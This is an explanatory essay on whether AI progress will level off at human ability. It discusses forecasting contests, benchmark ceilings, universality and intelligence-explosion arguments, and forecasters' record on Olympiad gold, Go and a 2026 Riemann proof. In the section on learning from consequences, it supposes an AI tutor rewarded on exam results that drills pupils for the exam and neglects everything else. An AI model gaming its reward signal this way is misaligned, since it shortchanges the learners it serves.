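A model learns nothing from this method if all its attempts fail. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* notes that many real tasks have no checkable reward, or only one that arrives after a long series of actions. If a model takes 200 steps to plan a product launch and the launch fails, the result doesn't show which step was the mistake. A checker also tests only what somebody thought to test, so a program can pass every test and still be too confusing to maintain.

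### Work that only people can judge

Silver and Sutton want AI to learn from the consequences of its actions in ordinary life. Someone who eats a cake can tell whether it is good, while an expert reading the recipe can only say whether it looks promising. A health assistant could learn from its users' sleep and heart rate, and a tutor from exam results. The tutor would be rewarded for a method that worked even if most teachers would dismiss it.

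This would get around the raters' limits in many fields where nobody can write a perfect checker. But a tutor that learned only from exam results might drill pupils for the exam and neglect everything else. Silver and Sutton suggest adjusting the reward when users dislike the outcome, which makes human judgment part of the training again. Learning from consequences can also be slow. Silver and Sutton point out that a new drug would still need trials, however quickly an AI designed it.

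For some work, such as writing novels or choosing research questions, human judgment is nearly the only measure of quality. The argument from imitation is strongest here, but the limit is the best work people can recognise, not the best they can produce. A model might learn to write better novels than any living novelist if readers could tell they were better, though it is much harder to see how it could learn to write novels whose merits no reader could recognise.

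Both men have since started companies based on their ideas. Silver's company trains AI without any human data, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Sutton's company, Oak Lab, aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Both men now have a financial interest in the claim that human data isn't enough, though they had already worked on the alternative for decades.

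### Whether progress slowed after imitation

Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing", but gave no figures. In that year's debate over Yudkowsky's picture of the village idiot and Einstein, one participant similarly suggested that language models quickly reached roughly human level because text by ordinary people is easy to collect in bulk. On this view, progress then became very slow because text that would teach a model to think like the cleverest people is much scarcer. If so, AI may have crossed the human range slowly because of how developers trained it, even if the range itself is narrow.

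Another participant replied that measured progress shows no such bend. The length of the tasks that AI can complete had kept growing smoothly, if anything a little faster than when developers were rapidly scaling up training on text. The first participant thought this was the wrong comparison, because a single training run takes a model from random output to roughly human level in months with no new ideas, while each later improvement needs new research. The other answered that performance still rises steadily as developers add computing power. A third said that the two might agree about the facts but be looking at different periods.

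Both could be right. If the gains from imitation were running out just as developers turned to automatically checked answers, the overall trend could stay smooth while one of the methods behind it stalled. A stall in imitation would then be a poor reason to expect AI as a whole to pause at human level.

If imitation holds AI near human level, AI should pull ahead of people where computers can check the answers and lag where only people can judge them. That roughly matches AI's record in mathematics and in freelance work, but freelance projects also differ from proofs in other ways. A fairer test would compare tasks of similar length and difficulty, some with automatic checks and some without. If AI kept improving on the tasks with automatic checks but levelled off on the others at about the best work that raters can recognise, that would be good evidence that human judgment was the limit.

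## Limits that come from tasks, tests or intelligence itself

However an AI learns, it can't get better results than its task allows. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly in an afternoon, and no machine will outplay that child, because two good players always draw. People who expect AI to stop at human level can point to limits like this one, to the maximum score on a test, or to a limit on intelligence in general. But any of these limits could be real without being near human level.

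### Games that leave no room

Noughts and crosses is easy to master because it has only 5,478 possible positions. Draughts has about 500 billion billion, far too many for anyone to learn, yet the best human player, Marion Tinsley, came close to perfection, losing fewer than ten games in some forty years. Because either side can force a draw, even a perfect machine would rarely have beaten him. In chess, engines had much more room to improve on the best human play.

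A game can therefore limit AI to human level, but only if the game is simple enough for people to have nearly mastered it. Few jobs are like that, since even the best surgeons and programmers make mistakes that someone more skilled would avoid.

### The role of chance

Chance limits performance too. In the long run, nobody can predict a fair coin correctly more than half the time, however intelligent they are.

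Forecasts of world events also depend partly on luck. Forecasters often measure their accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance of p and someone gives it a probability of q, their expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

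Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election, given everything anyone could find out beforehand. Someone who says 60% should expect a Brier score of 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. Better judgment can remove only the 0.01, because even a perfect forecaster, who says 70%, should expect a score of 0.21.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argued in 2025 that trained people are already close to this kind of limit. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) quotes their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

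This is one of the few arguments that gives a reason for a limit close to the best humans. But how much of an outcome is unpredictable depends on what the forecaster can find out. A forecaster who gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning based on the polls might give 90% after also reading every local newspaper. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that an AI can do a week's worth of human research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A machine may therefore be able to remove some of the error that no person could remove in the time available.

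### AI against the best human forecasters

Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. In October 2025 they still outperformed AI on the benchmark ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model (lower is better), and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

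AI systems seem to have caught up with superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

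Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed this in *Not So Fast*. It had several objections:

- The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to compare them with today's AI through a statistical adjustment.
- Those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams do better than individuals.
- Some of the questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are unlike those that decision makers ask.
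- AI systems may be copying market prices. The forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that some superforecasters worried an AI system could eventually come out ahead by luck, because the institute tests so many systems.

The institute acknowledges that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and says its results suggest parity rather than an AI lead. The objection about copying also has some support, since Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench by August had clearly beaten the market prices they were given. But the 527 include the superforecasters' median, so the result doesn't show that people had an advantage.

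The forecasting website Metaculus runs a comparison that avoids most of these problems. Ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems, or bots, predict the same new events as teams. In the spring round, which Wilson (2026) describes in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, and the bots couldn't see their answers. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

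100 × ln(b / h)

where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. A negative score means the bots did worse. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for each round. The last column of the table converts them into an example, in which the professionals gave the actual outcome a 60% chance.

| Round | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent forecast |
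|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 60% |

Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's earlier rounds, in which the professionals won by a large margin. By the spring of 2026 that margin had almost disappeared, and the difference was not statistically significant in either of the last two rounds. The best individuals may still have an edge, since four of the ten professionals outscored every bot in the summer.

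AI has also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with about fifty questions each season. People took the top two places in the spring, and Preseen's bot came third. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the cup for the first time. With so few questions, luck has a large effect on who wins.

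So far, these results are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. AI has caught up with the best forecasters but hasn't clearly passed them, and the change between spring and summer was too small to show whether the bots are still gaining. But we would see the same results if AI were about to overtake people, because it would have to draw level first. The contests also cover sport, business and technology, while the prediction was about geopolitics.

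Alexander expects a decisive answer within two years. He thinks that if AI levels off among the top humans, human level may be special in some way, and Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research. But that doesn't follow if chance stops AI from improving, because the luck involved in an election doesn't make a mathematical proof harder to find.

Metaculus could average the two teams' forecasts to check whether greater accuracy is possible. If the average clearly beat both teams, neither could have been at the limit of accuracy. AI forecasts are already much cheaper than human ones, even if they never become more accurate. Alexander paid $8 for a five-minute forecast of whether colds would become half as common by 2040. He estimates that a team of superforecasters would have charged tens of thousands of dollars and taken weeks.

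### When a test stops measuring progress

A test can make AI look stuck at human level while it is still improving. No system can score more than 100%, and mistakes in the answer key lower the highest achievable score further.

MMLU, for several years the best-known test of language models' knowledge, covers 57 subjects from law to astronomy. Its makers estimated that experts would score about 90%. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated that about 6.5% of its questions contained errors. A model that knew everything might therefore score only a few points higher than the experts.

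To see how this can look like a plateau, imagine a test with 1,000 questions, 60 of which have the wrong answer in the key. Someone who always gives the true answer will score 94%. Experts get 5% of the other 940 questions wrong, so they score 89.3%. An AI starts by getting 80% of the 940 wrong, and halves its error rate every year:

| Year | Errors on the 940 sound questions | Test score |
|---|---|---|
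| 0 | 80% | 18.8% |
| 1 | 40% | 56.4% |
| 2 | 20% | 75.2% |
| 3 | 10% | 84.6% |
| 4 | 5% | 89.3% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 91.7% |
| 6 | 1.25% | 92.8% |
| 7 | 0.6% | 93.4% |

The AI matches the experts in year 4. Its score rises by 70 points before then and by only 4 points in the next three years, so a graph would show a steep climb that flattens just above human level. But the AI's error rate halves every year, and by year 7 it makes an eighth as many real mistakes as the experts. A different set of 1,000 questions could easily change its score by a point, which is more than it gains in the final year.

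The AI could score above 94% only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key, perhaps because it had memorised them.

Tests tend to stop measuring improvement near human level because the people who write them usually need to know the answers, so they choose questions that experts can answer. When scores on such a test level off, that is weak evidence that AI has stopped improving. Testing the same systems on harder problems would show whether they had. AI's recent results on open problems in mathematics are better evidence in this respect, because nobody knew the answers beforehand.

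### Whether people are already universal

The physicist David Deutsch argues that no mind could be fundamentally more capable than ours. The argument builds on a result that Alan Turing published in 1936, that one machine can carry out any computation that any other can, given the right program and enough time and memory. Computer scientists call such a machine universal, or Turing complete. A simple version of the argument goes like this:

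1. A person with a pencil and paper can follow any program one step at a time.
2. An AI is a program running on a computer.
3. Given enough time and paper, a person can therefore compute anything that an AI can.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch makes the stronger claim that people are universal in what they can explain, as well as in what they can compute. He argues that an AI might think faster or remember more but could never have an idea that people were unable to understand, and that people could make up for their limited speed and memory by using computers.

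"Enough time" can be very long. A modern AI chip performs roughly a quadrillion simple operations a second. A person doing one operation a second without stopping would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of the chip's work. Anyone could in principle beat Magnus Carlsen at chess by working through a chess engine's program by hand, but calculating the first move would take longer than a lifetime.

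Paper is also a poor substitute for memory. A person can hold only a handful of new items in mind at once. Someone with two facts thousands of pages apart in their notes will connect them only if they think to look up both.

Universality doesn't guarantee good methods either. Someone can add up every whole number from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time, or they can notice that 1 and 1,000,000 add up to 1,000,001, that 2 and 999,999 do too, and that there are 500,000 such pairs. Anyone can use this shortcut once they've seen it, but they might not have found it themselves. A machine could be much better than us at finding shortcuts even if we could understand every one it found.

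A person can follow a program without understanding its results. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following instructions written in English. Turing's result is about following instructions, so Deutsch's claim about explanation needs further support.

Deutsch is right that people can use computers, but this doesn't always let them match AI. A chess player who just copies an engine's moves contributes nothing to the choice of moves.

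If people are universal, then both Carlsen and someone who learned chess yesterday are universal. So universality allows enormous differences in performance between people, and it can't rule out similar differences between people and machines. Deutsch's argument does put a limit exactly at human level, but only on what can be understood in principle. If it is correct, mathematicians should be able to understand any proof that AI finds, even if AI finds all of them first.

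### Diminishing returns to intelligence

Other arguments for a limit concern how hard it is to keep improving. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) criticises the idea that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate and quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, as in Good's intelligence explosion. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and gives four further reasons to doubt it.

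Good ideas become harder to find because researchers make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the end each doubling took eighteen times as much research as it had at the start.

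Bottlenecks can also slow the whole process. If engineers make nine-tenths of a program's work instantaneous but can't speed up the rest, the program will run only ten times as fast. Even an AI that designed better chips in seconds would have to wait for people or machines to mine the materials and build the factories.

Physical limits are another obstacle. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together makes chips harder to cool.

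Finally, more computing power doesn't bring a proportional increase in intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

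Thorstad also thinks supporters of the hypothesis rely on too little evidence. The philosopher David Chalmers suggests that a more intelligent designer will build a proportionately more intelligent system, and points out that Turing designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when most of the easy discoveries had not yet been made.

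None of this implies a limit at human level. Thorstad is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, and accepts that diminishing returns may not be a serious obstacle to going "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Diminishing returns matter for an AI that is supposed to improve many times over. AI could become better than the best human at every job without becoming a thousand times more intelligent than the average person.

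There are also good replies to Thorstad's argument against rapid growth. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses a standard economic model of research in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026):

rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is how efficiently AI uses computing power, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work, and β is above 0 because ideas get harder to find. If L stays the same, A grows more slowly than exponentially.

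But if AI does the research, a more efficient AI supplies more labour from the same chips. L becomes C × A, where C is the amount of computing power, and the formula becomes

rate of improvement in A = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 0.5, so growth is slower than exponential. With AI researchers, the exponent is 1.3 and growth is faster than exponential, even though ideas get harder to find at the same rate. If β were 1.2, the exponent would be only 0.6 even with AI researchers, and growth would again be slower than exponential. The outcome therefore depends on the values of λ and β, which nobody knows precisely.

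Ord doesn't think growth could continue like this for ever. In the most extreme version, A would become infinite on a particular date, so the time needed to develop each new generation of AI would have to shrink towards zero. That partly supports Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. Ord also notes that A measures efficiency, so the model describes a rapidly growing number of AI researchers rather than cleverer ones. But A could still rise by many orders of magnitude before growth levels off.

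Thorstad's evidence from games is also weaker than it looks, because the chess engines' steady gains in rating points are exponential by another measure. AI researcher Toby Walsh makes the same point about intelligence in general in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He uses it against predictions of an intelligence explosion, but it counts equally against evidence that progress is only linear.

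According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Walsh also asks why human level should be special, since many people expect rapid self-improvement to begin around there. The question is just as hard for anyone who expects progress to end there. Diminishing returns would cause a pause at human level only if the easy improvements happened to run out there.

### An argument from our place among observers

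Toby Pereira argues against superintelligence without considering how anyone would build it. *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2017) uses anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that we exist as the observers we are. (It has nothing to do with the company Anthropic.) If 95% of people have one version of a gene and you don't know which version you have, you should bet on the common one. Pereira thinks we should similarly reason as if our present experience were a random sample of all conscious experience, past and future, with larger minds having a larger share. The argument is then:

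1. If people create one superintelligent AI, many will probably follow.
2. These AIs would have most of all conscious experience.
3. If they did, a random sample of experience would probably belong to one of them, but ours belongs to humans.
4. People will therefore probably not create superintelligent AI.

Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving, and that if it does, human minds will have only 1% of all experience. By this reasoning, they should lower the 50% to about 1% when they learn that they are human. Reaching such a confident conclusion about a technology without knowing anything about it is suspicious. The argument fails if AI isn't conscious, or if we shouldn't treat our own experience as a random sample.

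Even if Pereira is right, the limit could be far above human level. The paper defines superintelligent AI as AI that exceeds the cleverest human by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. Pereira accepts that the argument doesn't identify any particular obstacle or show where progress would stop.

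## Forecasts, surprise and what people say afterwards

Anyone who expects AI to stop at human level should be surprised when a machine passes it, and AI has surprised many people since 2016. It is hard to tell afterwards what they had expected, but some of them had made numerical forecasts beforehand, which show how wrong they were and in which direction.

### Olympiad gold and three tests

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 people, a mix of superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. One was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and three others were about AI scores on MATH (problems from school mathematics contests), MMLU (a test of 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of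 text).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI did better than most participants expected in all four cases. These underestimates suggest a shared error, but they aren't four independent pieces of evidence, because anyone who underestimated the language models of 2023 to 2025 would have got all four wrong.

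Christiano and Yudkowsky, who had argued about AI for years, also made a public bet on the Olympiad, staking credibility instead of money. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance of AI winning gold in any year from 2022 to 2025 at 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. To an observer who had trusted them equally, a gold medal would make Yudkowsky twice as credible as Christiano. Without one, Christiano would be only about 1.1 times as credible as Yudkowsky (0.92/0.84), because both men had thought gold unlikely.

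Christiano, who lost in July 2025, had also written down in advance how losing would change his mind. For example, he would raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%.

Luck played some part in this. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems that Google's and OpenAI's models solved, just enough for gold, were no harder than problems AI could already solve. The sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Christiano had been more confident that AI would fail on the hardest problem, giving it a 4% chance of solving it in any of the four years. In 2025, neither company's model solved it.

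Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano expected AI to stop at human level. Yudkowsky had argued for about twenty years that it wouldn't, and he still thought gold was unlikely by 2025. One reader of Christiano's post believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%. Christiano guessed that most academics in AI would have agreed with him.

### Go and the Riemann hypothesis

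In January 2016, DeepMind revealed that AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. It had arranged a match in March against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* collected predictions. Toby Manning, who had refereed the match against Fan, said Go players had expected computers to take "another 10 years or so" to reach professional level. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose team had solved draughts, favoured Lee. He pointed out that Deep Blue had begun to beat chess grandmasters regularly in 1989 but took eight more years to beat the champion.

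*Part 4*, a blog post from April 2016, gathers other players' forecasts and puts Lee's support in polls on the eve of the match at 75% to 85%. Lee expected to win 5–0 or 4–1, but AlphaGo won 4–1.

The professionals had studied the October 2015 games against Fan, and they were probably right that Lee would have beaten the program that played them. But Changhyuk Yoo, the head coach of the Korean team, warned that nobody outside DeepMind knew how much the program had improved since. Lee knew there would have been updates, but thought that four or five months "isn't enough time to challenge me". In the Go forum discussion *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, Uberdude (2016) recalls expecting Lee to win 5–0 or 4–1, but being very uncertain for the same reason as Yoo.

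People who presumably knew less about Go did better. On the public forecasting site described in Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016), 571 people made forecasts, and AlphaGo became the favourite on 9 February, a month before the match. (Their final forecast was 98%, but by then they could watch the games.)

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised forecasters even more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that just before the proof in November 2026, the Metaculus forecast was about 2035, down from the 2040s in July.

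These dates make the crowd look slower than it was, because many forecasters don't come back to update their answers. Suppose 60 of 100 people entered 2045 in the summer and never updated it, while the other 40 have since changed their answer to 2029. The plain median will still be 2045. Mowshowitz thinks the real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026. Claude did no better than the crowd. It gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window, and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

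### Whether an expected stop explains the errors

All of these forecasts were too late or too low. We would see this if people expected AI to stop at human level, but also if they just underestimated how fast it was improving. The two explanations differ in where the errors would begin.

On a hypothetical test, a trained professional scores 60, while AI scores 40 and gains 10 points a year. Someone who expects AI to stop at the professional's level will forecast scores of 50, 60, 60 and 60 for the next four years. The actual scores will be 50, 60, 70 and 80, so the forecasts will be right until AI reaches human level and too low afterwards. Someone who expects a gain of only 5 points a year will forecast 45, 50, 55 and 60, which will be too low from the first year.

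The tournament looks like the second case. About a tenth of the contestants at the Olympiad, all of them school students, win gold. The MATH problems also come from school contests, and experts score about 90% on MMLU. A forecaster could have predicted all four outcomes without imagining a machine better than the best humans.

In an earlier contest, forecasters underestimated AI progress even when AI was well below expert level. In mid-2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional forecasters how much AI would improve on MATH and MMLU. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57.1%, but it reached 67.5%, more than 20 points below human experts. On MATH, AI reached 50.3%, a score the forecasters had considered extremely unlikely. They underestimated progress again in a second contest for 2023, and AI experts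 underestimated it even more.

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected far more progress than occurred in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't cautious about all technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, while the actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual participants also failed to beat a formula that continued the current trend, although many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which suits such a formula.

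In their surveys of AI researchers, Grace and her colleagues asked about 32 specific milestones at different points of the human range, which allows a finer comparison. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checked the answers in early 2023 and found that the researchers surveyed in 2016 had dated six milestones too early and six too late. The ones they dated too early included beating the best humans at StarCraft and at the video game Angry Birds, both by 2020, and folding laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021. People who thought AI would stop below the best humans wouldn't have made those mistakes.

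The researchers surveyed in 2022 did much worse. AI had reached nine of the milestones by early 2023, and the median forecast for each was later. The researchers didn't expect AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series until 2027, but a program had done so in 2019. They expected five of the nine to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT reached those three months after the survey.

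That record is a little unfair to the researchers. Their earliest median date for any milestone was 2024, so a check in early 2023 could reveal forecasts that were too late but not ones that were too early. Still, eight of the nine milestones came before the date by which the researchers had given them even a 10% chance, which is too many for the timing of the check to explain.

The forecasters' errors were about the same size for milestones that required expert performance as for the others. Of the nine milestones, two required AI to answer a type of factual question better than an expert, and one required it to play winning poker. AI reached these three an average of 5.8 years before the forecast date. It reached the other six, which included writing a school history essay and a simple sorting program, an average of 5.7 years early. Nine milestones are a very small sample, and some are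 hard to place on the human range, but if the forecasters had expected AI to stop at human level, the first figure should have been much larger than the second.

Alexander suspects that the researchers habitually say "six years" about any problem that seems hard but not impossible, so they would say 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. The typical forecast did move back by three years between the two surveys. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to write a good school history essay in 2023, which was exactly right, but in 2022 they expected it in 2025.

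Some forecasts were about right. At the end of 2024, 421 people predicted how AI would do in 2025, and Epoch AI reviewed the results:

| Test | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
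| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches the level of human experts. The median forecaster correctly predicted that AI would go from well below that level to slightly above it. The forecast for OSWorld was too low, but people complete about 72% of its tasks, so nearly all of the gap between the forecast and the result is below human level.

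The forecasters' most striking mistake was about revenue. They expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Revenue has no human level at which anyone could expect it to stop growing. Many of the forecasters who explained their reasoning had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold.

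Most respondents heard about the survey through an AI newsletter or its posts on X, and half expected HLMI by 2030. The general public might have been more reluctant to forecast that AI would pass the experts on RE-Bench. But respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 were at least as accurate as those who expected it sooner.

Even AI systems give late dates. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that when models predicted the dates of scientific advances, they were typically between four months and more than two years too late. They may have learned this from human writing. Or the researchers may have had the same problem as Alexander, since an advance that hasn't happened yet can't show that a forecast was too early.

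In the remaining two cases, Go and the Riemann hypothesis, forecasters did have to imagine a machine doing what no human could. Ke Jie, then one of the world's top Go players, said in 2016 that he used to think AI could never beat humans, or at least not within ten years. Most other Go forecasters expected machines to win eventually but were wrong about when. People had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, which would lead anyone to predict a distant date, whether they expected a human or a machine to prove it.

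### Mathematicians in 2026 and Go players in 2016

Two days after OpenAI released its solutions to hundreds of open problems in October 2026, Proofs and Prompts, a website run by mathematicians, asked its readers for their immediate reactions. In the resulting collection, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens says that the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis had seemed like "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was "stunned" to find that the solutions to two very different problems relied on a technique from Sauer's own papers. Xiaolei Wu, who saw nearly all the major open problems in group theory on OpenAI's list, had expected this day to come, "but maybe something like one year later".

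An error of one year is small, yet Wu spent the day in disbelief. Surprise therefore doesn't show that someone had thought the event impossible, or even that their forecast was bad. (The site published what people chose to send in, so it probably attracted those with the strongest feelings.)

Part of the surprise was about mathematics itself. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long assumed that such a proof would need new concepts, but the model found hidden connections between old ones. Someone who made that assumption could have known exactly what AI could do and still been astonished.

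Others were sceptical, with some reason. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI soon retracted or amended several of the papers. A senior mathematician found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in November left much less room for doubt, because a computer had checked it. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) compares the feeling to waking up and finding that the mountain outside your bedroom window has vanished. He also compares the proof to AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee, which Fan Hui called strange but beautiful.

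The Go players had been shocked too. Chris Maddison, who worked on AlphaGo, told the writer Haikara that shock was the overwhelming feeling at the press conference after the first game. But the players soon talked about what they could learn. Fan said that losing had been very hard, but that he would study the game and perhaps change how he played. The Chinese professional Shi Yue wanted to play against the program every day.

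Some mathematicians were hopeful too, but more wrote about loss. Nicholas Williams felt that an era when mathematicians distinguished themselves by solving problems was coming to an end. Henry Bradford worried that bright young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft. Henry Wilton was angry at OpenAI. He argued that open problems are a resource mathematicians have built up over centuries, and that the company was eroding the structure these problems give the field.

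Go players compete against each other, so they can still do so when a machine is stronger. A mathematician who has spent ten years on a problem loses the chance to solve it first once a machine has solved it. What each group lost seems enough to explain the difference in tone, without assuming that the mathematicians had been more certain AI would stop at human level.

### Betting on P versus NP

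After the Riemann proof, attention turned to P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026) describes people on social media panicking that AI would answer it and break the encryption that protects banks. Only a proof that the answer is yes could do that, and most experts believe the answer is no.

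Mowshowitz reports that the odds of someone settling the question before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week on a real-money betting market. He calls this an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low. The market also gave a 16% chance of a verified answer within the 37 days left in 2026, which he considers too high.

To justify moving from 5% (odds of 1 to 19) to 50% (even odds), the bettors had to think the Riemann proof was 19 times as likely when P versus NP was about to be solved as when it wasn't. Since no probability can exceed 100%, the proof can have had at most about a 5% chance if P versus NP wasn't about to be solved. Many people would have accepted that figure before October. After OpenAI's partial result it was probably too low, because by then the full proof was a natural next step whether or not a solution to P versus NP would follow.

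The bettors may have reasoned that both problems are famous and have defeated everyone, so a machine that can solve one can probably solve the other. That would be the assumption Dreyfuss and Raux found in their experiments, where people expected problems that are harder for humans to be harder for AI too. Or a few traders may have moved a small, neglected market. Either way, forecasters who had been too slow in the summer may have become too quick by late November, and a fixed belief that AI stops at human level would not easily explain that change.

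### Remembering that we knew all along

The bettors at least noticed that they had been wrong, which people often fail to do because of hindsight bias. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes this as overestimating how easy an outcome was to predict once we know it.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff first demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. As Scientific American's *The perils of hindsight judgment* describes, participants read 150-word accounts of historical or clinical events, each followed by four possible outcomes. Fischhoff told some of them which outcome had occurred. They judged that outcome to have been more likely than the other participants did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

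Roese and Vohs distinguish three forms of hindsight bias. Someone who said in 2022 that AI had a 5% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025 may, after it happens, remember having said 20%. They may believe that it was bound to happen, given how much money the companies were spending. Or they may believe that they saw it coming. Each form can occur without the others, although people who think they foresaw an event usually also think it was inevitable.

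According to Roese and Vohs, surprise can strengthen hindsight bias, but only if people find an explanation that makes sense of what happened. People can nearly always find one for AI's successes. They can explain its success at Go by the game's fixed rules and clear winner, and its success at mathematical proofs by the fact that a computer can check them. Both explanations are reasonable, but few of the people who now find them obvious used them to predict the results.

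The effect is modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, a random person who knew the outcome would give it a higher probability than a random person who didn't about 61% of the time. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to repeat the original experiment. One, with 890 participants, found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and the other two failed.

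Nobody seems to have tested whether people misremember their expectations of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute could, because it has a record of what each participant predicted in 2022. It would only have to ask participants what they remember predicting about the Olympiad and compare their answers with that record.

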